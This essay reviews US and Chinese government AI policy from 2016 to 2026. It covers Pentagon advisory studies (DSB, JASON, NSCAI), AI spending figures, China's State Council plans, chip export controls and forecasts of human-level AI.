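In its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), the Defense Science Board concluded that autonomy had reached a "tipping point" in value, though it admitted that this was difficult to quantify. Advisers from consulting, the defence and technology industries, the armed forces and universities took part in the study, according to Popular Science's *Pentagon Study Scrutinizes The Future Of Autonomous Robot War*. They finished gathering evidence in August 2015, seven months before the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. Many of their examples came from business, such as card companies that automatically checked more than 1,200 transactions a second for fraud. The board thought the Pentagon could build valuable systems for specific purposes without solving the problem of general intelligence.

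The acquisition chief, Frank Kendall, endorsed the study in a cover memo. Inside Defense quotes his warning that adversaries were developing autonomous systems "at a rapid rate". His office had requested the study and the Third Offset was already under way, so his endorsement is weak evidence that the board changed anyone's mind.

JASON's case is more revealing, because the official who commissioned its study plainly wanted a different answer. The Pentagon's research office wrote in its instructions that existing machines worked well in narrow, structured settings but coped badly with open and uncertain ones, and that to fix this "we must develop the science base" for AGI. When the office asked whether the necessary breakthroughs had occurred, JASON replied "Generally speaking, no". AI had made enormous progress, but one domain at a time. JASON also answered "No" when asked whether researchers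 understood human social thinking well enough to design machines that people would trust.

Seventeen people briefed JASON in the summer of 2016, and seven of them gave talks with general or human-level AI in the title. Several were university researchers who had spent years on the subject. JASON still advised against a large programme, so its verdict was more independent of its sponsor than Lighthill's had been in 1972.

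The third group, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), answered to Congress as well as the Pentagon. A 2018 defence bill created it to guide policymakers. Members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the commissioners (The Washington Times, 2021). Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was chair, and Robert Work, deputy secretary of defence until 2017, was vice-chair. The commission had far more influence over legislation than the other two groups. In 2020 it issued early proposals, including *First Quarter Recommendations*, in time for that year's defence and budget bills. It later supplied draft laws and executive orders with its final report.

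### From a "modest" portfolio to $32 billion a year

Because money was tight, the Defense Science Board chose not to recommend any major new programmes. It proposed ten demonstrations, such as undersea drones that would clear mines, and five harder "stretch problems", one of them on swarms of cheap autonomous machines. It considered better testing, purchasing and training more urgent than any single weapon. The Pentagon had already started on some of this. The Federation of American Scientists (2017) noted that the department announced a demonstration of drone swarms in January 2017, seven months after the board delivered its report, which is too soon for the report to have prompted the work.

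JASON recommended steady basic research across the fastest-moving parts of AI. It advised that "DoD's portfolio in AGI should be modest", because artificial general intelligence was "not currently a rapidly advancing area of AI". It thought using AI to help people do their jobs was much more promising.

The commission asked for far more in March 2021, when NSCAI's *Final Report* recommended raising non-defence spending on AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. The American Institute of Physics described this as doubling the budget every year, which implies a starting point of about $1 billion in 2021. The Pentagon's own spending on AI research was to grow from about $1.5 billion to $8 billion a year by 2025, according to Marine Corps Times' *Wakeup call report calls for massive AI investments to counter China* (2021).

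In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work called $40 billion for AI research "a modest down payment". They did not say over what period the government would spend it, but it equals the sum of the two annual targets. They also wanted perhaps $35 billion to bring advanced chip-making back to the United States, and envisioned "hundreds of billions in federal spending in the coming years".

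The commission considered these sums urgent because it thought China could overtake the United States as the world leader in AI within a decade. It did not justify them by predicting human-level machines. NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context* described an "age of deployed AI" in which programs were already useful but still narrow and short of common sense. Feigenbaum and McCorduck had made the same kind of argument about Japan in 1983, but they had warned about machines that nobody had built, while the commission could point to working products in both the United States and China.

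### The last 20 per cent

All three groups thought the Pentagon should do more with AI, but JASON was the most worried about whether commercial success would carry over to the battlefield. JASON wrote that software that meets 80 per cent of a need may be good enough to sell, but that many military uses also require the other 20 per cent. A convoy of driverless trucks following one human driver might manage a highway easily, but it would also have to cope with a flat tyre, or with a traffic light that changed while half the trucks were still crossing.

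The group expected deep learning to be especially weak on what engineers call the "ilities", such as reliability, maintainability and verifiability. The boundaries a network learns between millions of possible inputs are too intricate for anyone to inspect, so engineers have little sense of when it will fail. Parnas had made a similar complaint about rule-based programs in 1985, although engineers could at least read the rules in those programs.

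The Defense Science Board also treated trust as the central problem, but it thought the Pentagon could build trust while moving faster. It wanted immediate action because adversaries could buy the same technology. JASON recommended turning AI into a proper engineering discipline and warned that the lack of one could prevent AI from being used in weapons. The commission wanted more research on reliability, but it maintained that the Pentagon's existing review procedures could keep autonomous weapons safe and lawful.

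### Maven, the Joint AI Center and AI Next

Project Maven was the first big test of deep learning in American military operations. RAND's *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence* describes it as a tool to help analysts search large quantities of drone video. The report places it in a middle category of "mission-support" AI, between office software, where errors matter little, and weapons, where they can kill people. Analysts could check the program's findings, so the Pentagon could use deep learning without first solving the reliability problem.

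Work, still deputy secretary, set up Maven in an April 2017 memorandum. He wrote that "numerous studies" had shown the need to use AI more effectively, but named none. The project began three months after JASON's report and fitted its advice to label the Pentagon's own data for research, as well as the board's proposals for analysing sensor data and captured media more quickly. Either study could have been among those Work meant. But he had championed the Third Offset since 2014, and the backlog of unwatched video was sufficient reason to start the project.

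The Department of Defense then created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in June 2018 to spread AI across the department. Patrick Shanahan, Work's successor, justified it by citing that year's National Defense Strategy, a policy statement rather than an expert assessment. Congress then required an outside review of the department's progress in AI, which the centre sponsored. *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf et al., 2020) drew on interviews with officials, academics and company experts, and reported serious weaknesses in every area it examined. Because the centre was paying a contractor to review its own department, these unfavourable findings are more credible than favourable ones would have been.

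DARPA announced its AI Next campaign in September 2018 and promised $2 billion over several years. The money covered existing programmes as well as new ones, according to GovCIO Media's *DOD Wants Third-Wave AI Tech*. DARPA relied on its own account of the field, in which a first wave of AI used handwritten rules, a second learned from data, and a third would adapt to new situations. John Launchbury, who ran one of DARPA's offices, had presented the agency's view to JASON in 2016, so in this case the agency also advised the experts.

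One AI Next programme, SAIL-ON, aimed to build systems that could cope with surprises, such as a change to the rules of chess mid-game. This was very close to what the research office had wanted when it asked JASON about AGI. JASON had advised keeping AGI spending modest, but DARPA evidently thought it could pursue some of the same goals without calling the work AGI.

### What the Pentagon spent

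The Pentagon had no consistent way of counting its AI spending. The Congressional Research Service put unclassified investment at just over $600 million in fiscal 2016. The department requested $927 million for AI and machine learning in 2020 and $841 million for AI in 2021. It listed autonomous systems separately, at $3.7 billion in 2020 and $1.7 billion in 2021. The two categories together came to about $2.5 billion for 2021, a billion more than the commission's estimate of current spending on AI research.

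*U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, helps to explain the confusion. More than two-thirds of the Pentagon's science and technology money for AI also related to autonomy, but less than a third of its money for autonomy related to AI. An official could therefore move a large sum into or out of the AI budget by reclassifying drones. CSET also found that basic research on AI was probably smaller than earlier estimates, and that three programmes accounted for about 80 per cent of it.

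Spending on AI almost certainly rose between 2016 and 2021, since the Pentagon created a new centre and a major video project in those years. But the figures are too rough to show a jump after any particular report. Spending later fell far short of the commission's larger targets. The commission's plan called for $16 billion for non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025, but the government was spending roughly $3.3 billion by then, according to CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*.

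### Advisers with something to sell

Four of the commission's fifteen members held senior jobs at companies that sold cloud computing, the rented computing power on which most AI runs. Safra Catz ran Oracle, Andrew Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, Eric Horvitz was Microsoft's chief scientific officer and Andrew Moore led AI work at Google's cloud division. The commission recommended a national research infrastructure that would include cloud computing, and wanted the government to strengthen American companies by "creating markets for AI". Critics could reasonably say that these members were advising the government to buy their own companies' products.

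Schmidt also faced the charge personally when CNBC reported in October 2022 that he had invested in AI start-ups while he chaired the commission. His spokesperson said he had followed all its rules. That addresses whether he acted legally, but disclosing a financial interest does not remove it.

The commissioners defended their advice by pointing to their experience and how widely they had consulted. Schmidt and Work wrote that the business leaders were the most frustrated by slow progress in government "because they know it's possible for large institutions to adopt AI". Commissioners and staff had taken part in hundreds of discussions with academics, ethicists, soldiers and diplomats. Most commissioners did not work for the big cloud companies, and several came from universities, research institutes or earlier government careers.

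Advisers with less to gain than the commission's members had given similar advice. JASON had also recommended shared computing for the Pentagon's researchers, including large banks of the chips used to train networks, and had warned that only organisations with large data sets and many chips could do the most advanced work. The commission's diagnosis therefore did not depend on its members' interests. However, neither JASON nor the Defense Science Board had proposed anything like $32 billion a year, and the budget is where advisers with something to gain would have had most reason to ask for more.

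In December 2022 the Pentagon awarded the same four companies, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, a shared cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. However, the department had been trying to buy a common cloud system since before the commission existed. Work's interest was different, since he was urging Congress to expand a policy he had helped to start.

### How the forecasts fared

JASON was right that the small community working on AGI was not advancing quickly in 2016, but wrong to expect that deep learning might "impact AGI only modestly". A single general-purpose system built from deep networks can now hold conversations, write software and do mathematical research from instructions in ordinary language.

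The error came partly from treating AGI as a separate subject with its own researchers. JASON looked for progress among people who used the label and found little. Only one of its seventeen briefers worked for a technology company. JASON also thought that deep learning, apart from some special cases, depended on large sets of examples that people had labelled. Language models largely avoid this need by learning to predict the next word in ordinary text, which requires no labelling. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind most of these models, in June 2017, five months after JASON's report.

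JASON came close to a better forecast in places. It described a street scene with an accordion player and noted that no machine could yet predict whether a passer-by would put money in his tip bag, but thought deep learning might give a plausible answer if it had a large enough record of human activity. It also recalled that people had once expected Go to require something like human intelligence, until a program won by combining neural networks with fast search. JASON concluded that the program had won without general intelligence, though it could also have concluded that experts are poor judges of which tasks require it.

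Whether JASON was right also depends on what AGI means. The group sometimes defined it as the ability to do any intellectual task a person can, and sometimes as the ability to set independent goals. Today's systems have come much closer to meeting the first definition than JASON expected. Progress toward the second is harder to judge because people still give these systems most of their goals.

The commission admitted in 2021 that forecasting AI was difficult. It wrote that five years earlier, few people would have predicted programs whose prose was almost indistinguishable from a person's. JASON was hearing its briefings at that time. The commission correctly saw "no AI slowdown in sight", but it did not foresee how soon its description of AI as narrow would be out of date.

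The Defense Science Board sorted capabilities into those available in 2016, those likely in the near term and those possible in the long term. It gave no dates, but the order was partly wrong. It expected provably correct behaviour from groups of machines before general-purpose reasoning, but machines now reason across many subjects and engineers still cannot prove how a large network will behave. The board also thought that large numbers of cars able to drive themselves on freeways in good weather might be on the road by 2017, which was several years too early. JASON made a similar mistake when it wrote that policy was holding back self-driving cars more than technology was. In the same report, it more sensibly expected military ground vehicles to need at least a decade of difficult work.

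It is unclear whether JASON's mistake about AGI harmed the Pentagon. If the group had recommended a large programme in 2017, much of the money might have gone to approaches its briefers favoured, such as hand-designed models of human thought, which did not produce today's general systems. Private companies paid for most of the research that produced them. In November 2024 another advisory body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, gave Congress the opposite advice, and its first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI.

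## China's state AI programme, 2016–2026

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Chinese documents support a weak version of the common explanation that China was reacting to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and China's Ke Jie, then the world's top player, in May 2017. They offer little support for the belief, held by some American analysts, that Beijing has been racing towards AGI ever since.

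### AlphaGo and the "Sputnik moment"

Two professors who had advised on China's AI plan told The New York Times in 2017 that the Go program AlphaGo had shocked Chinese officials much as the Soviet satellite Sputnik shocked the United States in 1957. American politicians had responded to Sputnik by spending heavily on science. Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, and Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) both took the phrase "Sputnik moment" from the Times article. Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI* summarised the same interviews more cautiously, saying that the Go defeats "played a role". The professors' account is the best-known evidence for the story, but the Times did not name them, so readers cannot check their part in the planning.

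The technology investor Kai-Fu Lee notes in *AI Superpowers* that the plan appeared less than two months after Ke Jie resigned his last game. According to Axios, the authorities had blocked live coverage of that match, which suggests that they found the prospect of defeat embarrassing. But by then they had been working on the plan for almost a year. At a briefing the day after the plan's release, Li Meng, a vice-minister of science and technology, said that Xu Kuangdi and other members of China's national academies had proposed a major AI programme in July 2016, and that the leadership had quickly agreed (State Council Information Office, 2017).

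The science ministry asked the Chinese Academy of Engineering to draft a strategy for leading the world in AI by 2030. According to Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016), the academy's expert committee held its founding meeting on 1 September 2016. In February 2017, three months before the Chinese Go champion Ke Jie lost to AlphaGo, the government added AI to its list of science "megaprojects", a status that brings substantial funding.

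The Chinese government already had an AI policy when Lee Sedol lost to AlphaGo in 2016. In 2015 the State Council had launched "Internet Plus", a campaign to bring the internet into traditional industries, and its guidelines included public AI services. The planning ministry published a three-year AI plan in May 2016, and CSET's translation, *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, gives its purpose as carrying out the 2015 policy. Lee's defeat could have prompted a proposal by academicians for a national AI effort, *关于发展我国人工智能技术与产业的建议* (2016), which came four months later in a Chinese science journal and opened with the match.

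Some Chinese researchers were also unimpressed by the match. The Fudan Development Institute's *AlphaGo's vitory over Lee Sedol, not surprising* reports that Zhang Wenqiang, who ran an AI laboratory at Fudan University, compared it to Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deng Zhidong of Tsinghua University said in an interview for *"弱人工智能+"时代来了* ("The age of 'weak AI plus' has arrived", 2016) that machines had nearly matched people at perception but that research on human-like understanding was still struggling.

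AlphaGo probably helped the academicians win a quick decision, because every Chinese official could understand a Go match. The match did not start Chinese AI policy. The Japanese announcement of 1981 had similarly helped British researchers by giving ministers a reason to approve a programme the researchers already wanted.

### The scientists who advised on the plan

Li said that several hundred experts had taken part, from the national academies, universities and companies. One of the most prominent was Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist and member of the Academy of Engineering. Pan (2016), in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, argued that AI had entered a new stage because of the internet, cheap sensors and large quantities of data. He recommended five lines of research:

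- turning large data sets into usable knowledge;
- "crowd intelligence", which combines the work of many people online;
- "cross-media intelligence", which links text, images and sound;
- systems in which people and machines work together;
- autonomous machines, such as driverless vehicles.

The State Council's plan lists all five among the areas in which China was to make important progress by 2020. This is much clearer evidence of expert influence than the AlphaGo story. The case also shows why advisers' interests matter, because Pan had co-written the paper he cited for "cross-media computing". In November 2017 Wang Zhigang, the minister-designate of science and technology, announced a 27-member committee to advise on carrying out the plan. CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* lists Pan as its head.

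Pan drew lessons from earlier state programmes. He thought the Lighthill report had condemned AI in its infancy, and that Japan's Fifth Generation project showed that software should come before hardware. He put the Japanese project's cost at $850 million, about twice the official figure. In his view, AI had repeatedly failed because researchers' methods did not suit the information available at the time. This conclusion was convenient for someone proposing a new programme, because it implied that the old failures no longer counted against the field.

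Pan wrote that machines might surpass people in specialised fields but were unlikely to do so in general intelligence within 60 years. Li told reporters that "strong AI", close to human intelligence, would need a breakthrough in brain science, and that experts around the world generally expected it around 2050. At almost the same time, the JASON scientific advisers told the Pentagon that AGI was not advancing rapidly. Advisers in both countries therefore thought AGI was distant, but China launched a large programme because its planners expected narrower systems to bring benefits much sooner.

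Both Chinese forecasts now look too cautious. Companies have built general-purpose systems by training neural networks on huge amounts of text, without the breakthrough in brain science that Li thought necessary. The plan was closer to this approach, as it called for research on learning without labelled examples and for models built around understanding ordinary language.

### Targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030

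*China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (translated by Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017) gives foreign competition as one of the main reasons for acting. It describes AI as "a new focus of international competition" and states that the major developed countries were issuing plans to strengthen their economies and protect their security, and that China had to "firmly seize the strategic initiative". It also acknowledges that China lacked major original results in theory, algorithms and advanced chips, and had far too few leading researchers.

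They set these targets:

| | 2020 | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General aim** | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | Lead the world in some technologies and applications | Lead the world in theory, technology and applications |
| **Core AI industry, yuan** | Over 150 billion | Over 400 billion | Over 1 trillion |
| **Related industries, yuan** | Over 1 trillion | Over 5 trillion | Over 10 trillion |

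The sums are targets for companies' output, not budgets. A trillion yuan was worth about $150 billion at the time. Ding calculated that even the first target would require the core industry to grow tenfold in three years, but he relied on a market research firm's estimate of the industry's size, and the boundary between "core" and "related" was vague.

When a television reporter asked whether China meant to challenge American dominance, Li replied that the plan was not aimed at any country and followed from China's own needs. A minister would be expected to say this, but much of the plan does concern domestic problems, such as slower growth, an ageing population and the government's wish for tighter control of public security. In 2017 the plan's translators offered several interpretations of it. According to DigiChina's *AI Policy and China*, one saw it as a legacy of central planning and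 "not a moonshot", while another saw it as a bureaucratic manoeuvre by the officials who wrote it.

Chinese models had become competitive by 2026. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) counted seven Chinese models among the top 28 in an independent ranking that March, more than any country except the United States. Chinese companies had gained users around the world by charging less and releasing models that anyone could download. The goal for 2025 was therefore within reach, at least for some products, although the state was not solely responsible for what private companies built.

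### How much has the state spent?

No single budget covers the programme. Li said central and local governments, companies and private investors would all contribute, and that the state would pay for the most important and forward-looking work and leave the rest to business. The spending totals commonly cited therefore include very different things.

The central government's science budget reached 398 billion yuan, about $55 billion, in 2025, according to Meta-Guide's *China's Accelerated Rise in AI*. *Beijing Just Dropped a Five-Year Plan, and AI Got Top Billing* (2026) gives a figure of $62 billion for 2026. Both figures cover all of science, and AI's share is unclear.

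Local governments have mostly acted as investors. The city of Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the national plan came out. Meta-Guide reports a Federal Reserve estimate that local government venture funds invested $912 billion over a decade, of which about $184 billion went to nearly 10,000 "AI-related" firms, an average of roughly $18 million each. In 2018, Ding estimated that government funds had invested little more than $1 billion in start-ups. Rapid growth could explain some of the difference, but the two estimates must also be based on different definitions. Unlike with a research grant, the government may get its money back when it buys a stake in a company.

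Announced totals are the least reliable figures. In March 2025 the government announced $138 billion in venture funds for AI and quantum technology over twenty years, or about $7 billion a year if spent evenly. Meta-Guide also lists a national AI investment fund of 600 billion yuan. That would be one and a half times the entire central science budget, so the figure probably has an extra zero.

Bank of America projected that organisations in China would invest 600 to 700 billion yuan in AI equipment and buildings in 2025, with up to 400 billion of it coming from government. If that is right, the state planned to spend about as much on AI facilities as the central government spent on all science. Either local governments would have had to supply much of the money, or the bank was using a very broad definition of AI. Public support for Chinese AI has clearly been large, probably tens of billions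 of dollars a year including local investment, but any precise figure would be unreliable.

### Does Beijing want AGI?

The best-known recent policy, "AI Plus", aims to get people to use AI. It first appeared in the government's annual work report in 2024, according to China Daily (2025), and the State Council issued detailed guidelines in August 2025. The guidelines set a target of 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here*, writes that they cover subjects as varied as AI models for scientists, medical diagnosis and companionship programs.

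In the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, Zhang and Huo (2025) defended the policy by citing President Xi Jinping's instruction to "stress application orientation". Zhang Yaqin is a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, and Huo Fupeng runs a centre at the national planning ministry. Another adviser, the legal scholar Zhou Hui, helped draft the guidelines. ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan* quotes him as saying the drafters agreed that "a lack of development would be the biggest safety risk". This is an argument for spreading the technology quickly through the economy.

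The five-year plan for 2026–2030, which China's legislature passed in March 2026, mentions general AI. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, an online post about the document, translates the passage as an instruction to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The passage takes up less than half a sentence in about 140 pages and gives no date or budget.

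Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) called the plan the first important national policy document to mention AGI. That claim depends on translating *tongyong rengong zhineng* as AGI, but the phrase can also mean "general-purpose AI", a system that can do many different jobs. High Capacity, a newsletter on Chinese industry, has pointed out that the 2017 plan used the same phrase once, in a passage on mathematical models. If the phrase means AGI in both documents, the new plan is not the first to mention it. If it means "general-purpose AI", neither document contains an explicit AGI goal.

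The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that Beijing is pursuing AGI as well as wide use of AI. It cites a 2018 meeting at which Xi urged scientists to "bravely venture into the uncharted zones" of AI and seek disruptive breakthroughs. The article treats this as a continuation of the 2017 plan's "AGI objectives", and so relies on the disputed translation. Xi's speech shows that the leadership wanted China at the frontier of AI research, but not that it believed one system would soon match people at nearly everything.

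Even a brief mention in a five-year plan may have consequences, because officials' promotions usually depend on such priorities, as one commenter argued in reply to the post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. The plan also promises "extraordinary measures" for AI and other advanced technologies, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). The computers and engineers needed for general-purpose models would be just as useful to a laboratory pursuing AGI.

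Other analysts drew the opposite conclusion from the same documents. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* found that the five-year plan put broad deployment first. Caixin called the central government's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" given how well Chinese companies were doing.

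The evidence better supports the analysts who think Beijing prioritises using AI over pursuing AGI. The government has published dates and percentages for adoption, but on AGI it has offered only a phrase of uncertain meaning. Published plans cannot rule out a secret programme, and private Chinese laboratories may have greater ambitions than the ministries do. Beijing may also be concentrating on adoption because it lacks the advanced chips to compete on the largest models, in which case its goals could change if it got more chips.

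Li gave his date of 2050 before modern language models existed, so it may not reflect Beijing's current view. More recent public comments by Chinese experts have often been about how far China is behind the United States rather than how far away AGI is. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (January 2026) reported that Chinese technology leaders were lowering expectations of overtaking American companies, in contrast to the government's bold targets.

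### The shortage of computing power

Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, and the best come from the American company Nvidia. The United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022. Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, makes far fewer chips, and they are less powerful.

The research group Epoch AI estimated the gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's computing output by multiplying each company's supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, by the amount of computing it gets from each unit of memory. In 2026 Nvidia had 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei and nearly three times as much computing per unit, so its total output was over 200 times as large. Epoch expects Nvidia's advantage in memory to fall to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese factories make more, but its advantage in computing per unit to rise to nine times, which would leave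 its total output about 100 times as large as Huawei's. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would still produce only about 11 per cent as much computing as Nvidia.

These figures compare what the two companies make, so they exaggerate the difference between the two countries. Chinese companies also own Nvidia chips and rent computers abroad, while Nvidia sells its output around the world. Comparing individual sites avoids some of this problem. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

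Estimates for China as a whole are much less certain. Analysts usually convert different chips into equivalents of one Nvidia model, the H100, by comparing their maximum speeds, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. However, chips rarely run at their maximum speed, and Chinese chips are further held back by their software, which Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes as unstable and poorly documented. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips when they can get them.

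American supporters of the controls use such comparisons to defend them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce for itself until at least 2028. The argument is plausible, but a large gap in computing power does not mean an equally large gap in results. Chinese companies produced a quarter of the models in Caixin's ranking despite the shortage.

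Beijing was already seeking technological self-reliance before the controls. Li named advanced chips as a weakness in 2017, and Ding described in 2018 how the state was funding "national champions" in chips. The controls made this policy more urgent, and Beijing has since put more emphasis on it. Zhang and Huo list self-reliance among Xi's instructions for AI, and Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, names it and wide adoption as main themes of the new plan.

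### Whose claims moved whose money?

American plans gave Chinese officials an argument for their programme, but did not start it. In October 2016, a month after the Academy of Engineering's committee first met, the White House published its strategy for AI research, which noted that China had overtaken the United States in the number of papers mentioning deep learning. Within weeks a state newspaper was asking Chinese executives about this finding (Liu, 2016, *Tech savvies' views on China's AI 'fever'*). Li later confirmed that the drafters had studied foreign governments' plans and the strategies of large foreign companies. The lesson he emphasised was the need to recruit talented researchers. Ding found that Chinese planners used American strategy in particular as a reference point.

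American forecasts of AGI have had less direct effect, since Chinese planners did not adopt them as a reason for spending, but they may have had an indirect one. High Capacity describes a belief in Washington that the first country to reach AGI would gain overwhelming power, and says this belief became an important reason for the chip controls. If so, American experts' timelines helped push Chinese money into chip factories, even though Beijing did not share their expectations about AGI.

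Chinese claims have mattered in Washington mainly as a warning. Axios covered the 2017 plan under a headline about an "AI war", although Ding's rough index of each country's research, data, chips and companies gave China about half the American score. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI warned that China might take the lead within a decade. This roughly matched the State Council's target of 2030, though that target was a government ambition rather than an expert forecast. The US government never came close to meeting the commission's larger spending targets.

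In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful, inexpensive model, and this time Americans talked of a Sputnik moment. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, people overstated DeepSeek's technical advances, but the alarm revealed how complacent many Americans had become. As with AlphaGo in China, a working program from abroad got politicians' attention more easily than years of expert reports had.

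## Forecasts of human-level AI and American state spending, 2022–2026

The American chip controls that left Chinese AI companies short of computing power began on 7 October 2022, less than eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Forecasts that AGI was a few years away became common in Washington after that release, so they can't explain the first controls. They might explain why a congressional commission later proposed a crash programme to build AGI, the president compared a science programme to the Manhattan Project, and Congress told the Pentagon to prepare for AGI. However, officials rarely gave an expected date for AGI as their reason for these actions, and the public money involved was small compared with what companies were spending.

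### The 2022 chip controls

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted sales to China of advanced chips, computers containing them, and some of the equipment for making them. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* called the policy a landmark in U.S.-China relations because it stopped designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling China their best AI chips.

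The official reason for the export controls concerned computers that China was already building. Thompson Hine SmarTrade's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022) quotes the Bureau of Industry and Security's warning that China was "rapidly developing exascale supercomputing capabilities" (a billion billion calculations a second) and that these had military uses. The bureau mentioned AI as one of the things such computers could improve. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies like advanced chips, but he gave no date for any capability.

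Experts on AI policy helped shape the decision. Alan Estevez took charge of the bureau in the spring of 2022, and *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future* describes a breakfast he had soon afterwards with two White House officials, Tarun Chhabra and Jason Matheny, the founder of the research centre CSET. Chhabra and Matheny belonged to a group of scholars whose ideas became policy unusually fast, and former officials gave much of the credit to Chhabra's determination. Chhabra's own explanation is that American technology should not help adversaries build AI for use against American troops. He now works for Anthropic, a leading AI company. He and his colleagues may also have expected AGI soon, but the bureau's published case for the controls did not depend on it.

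The export controls grew stricter for a while. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes how the government blocked exports of the chips, then of the software and machines for making them, then of the parts for building those machines. An update in October 2023 closed loopholes.

Under President Donald Trump the policy became less consistent, although forecasters expected AGI sooner than before. According to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, bypassed the bureaucracy and struck deals directly with the president. When a reporter asked in August 2025 about selling China a weaker version of Nvidia's B300 chip, Trump said he thought Huang was "coming to see me again about that". In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, an older but still powerful chip. This would be a strange choice for a government that expected control of AGI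 to be settled within a few years, unless it believed that keeping China dependent on American chips was worth the risk.

The government tightened the controls again with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. The rule closed a gap in the policy, because Chinese laboratories had been renting Nvidia chips abroad.

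### Company forecasts reach Congress

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI might be able to supply the missing steps for a large-scale biological attack. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, testified in September 2024 that many people at the leading companies expected to reach AGI in ten or twenty years, and some in one to three. Senators learned what insiders believed but couldn't check the reasoning behind it.

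The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has collected other examples. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company knew how to build AGI. Two months later Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said AGI was five to ten years away. *Bipartisan Report Recommends Manhattan Project Approach to Develop Advanced AI Systems* (Rinko, 2024) reported that Altman and Elon Musk thought the first AGI could arrive in 2025, but no system that year could do most intellectual work as well as people.

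The speakers also meant different things by AGI. Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly agreed to define it as AI that could generate $100 billion in profits. A legislator told that AGI was two years away might have been hearing a forecast about science, jobs or a company's earnings.

### Counting orders of magnitude

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) made a much more detailed case, which outsiders could check. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems far more capable than people, published the 165-page essay series in June 2024. By then he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI (Axios, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, 2024). He argued it was "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, which was what he meant by AGI.

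He extended two trends. Developers had been increasing the computing power used to train the best models by a factor of roughly 3.2, or half an order of magnitude, each year. Better algorithms gave a similar yearly gain by getting more out of each unit of computing. Together the two trends multiply "effective compute" by ten each year, so they would multiply it by 10,000 in the four years after GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

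Aschenbrenner's headline figure was 100,000 rather than 10,000 because it used a more optimistic assumption about investment. He thought a hundredfold increase in raw computing was very likely by the end of 2027, and a thousandfold increase plausible if someone built a training cluster costing more than $100 billion. With a hundredfold gain from algorithms, the first assumption gives 10,000 and the second 100,000. His full range was 1,000 to a million. At 100,000, a company could repeat GPT-4's training, which he supposed had taken three months, in about a minute, compared with about thirteen minutes at 10,000.

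The last jump of this size was from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023, when effective compute grew between 30,000 and a million times. He compared the first model to a preschool child and the second to a bright high-school student, and reasoned that another such jump should produce something like an expert with a doctorate.

Aschenbrenner also expected gains from what he called "unhobbling", or removing obstacles that keep a model from using abilities it already has. For example, developers can let it work through a problem in steps or give it a web browser. On one set of tasks, a basic version of GPT-4 succeeded 5 per cent of the time. Further training raised this to 20 per cent by the model's release, and better training, tools and supporting software later raised it to nearly 40 per cent. He expected such changes to turn chatbots into agents that could work alone on a project for weeks.

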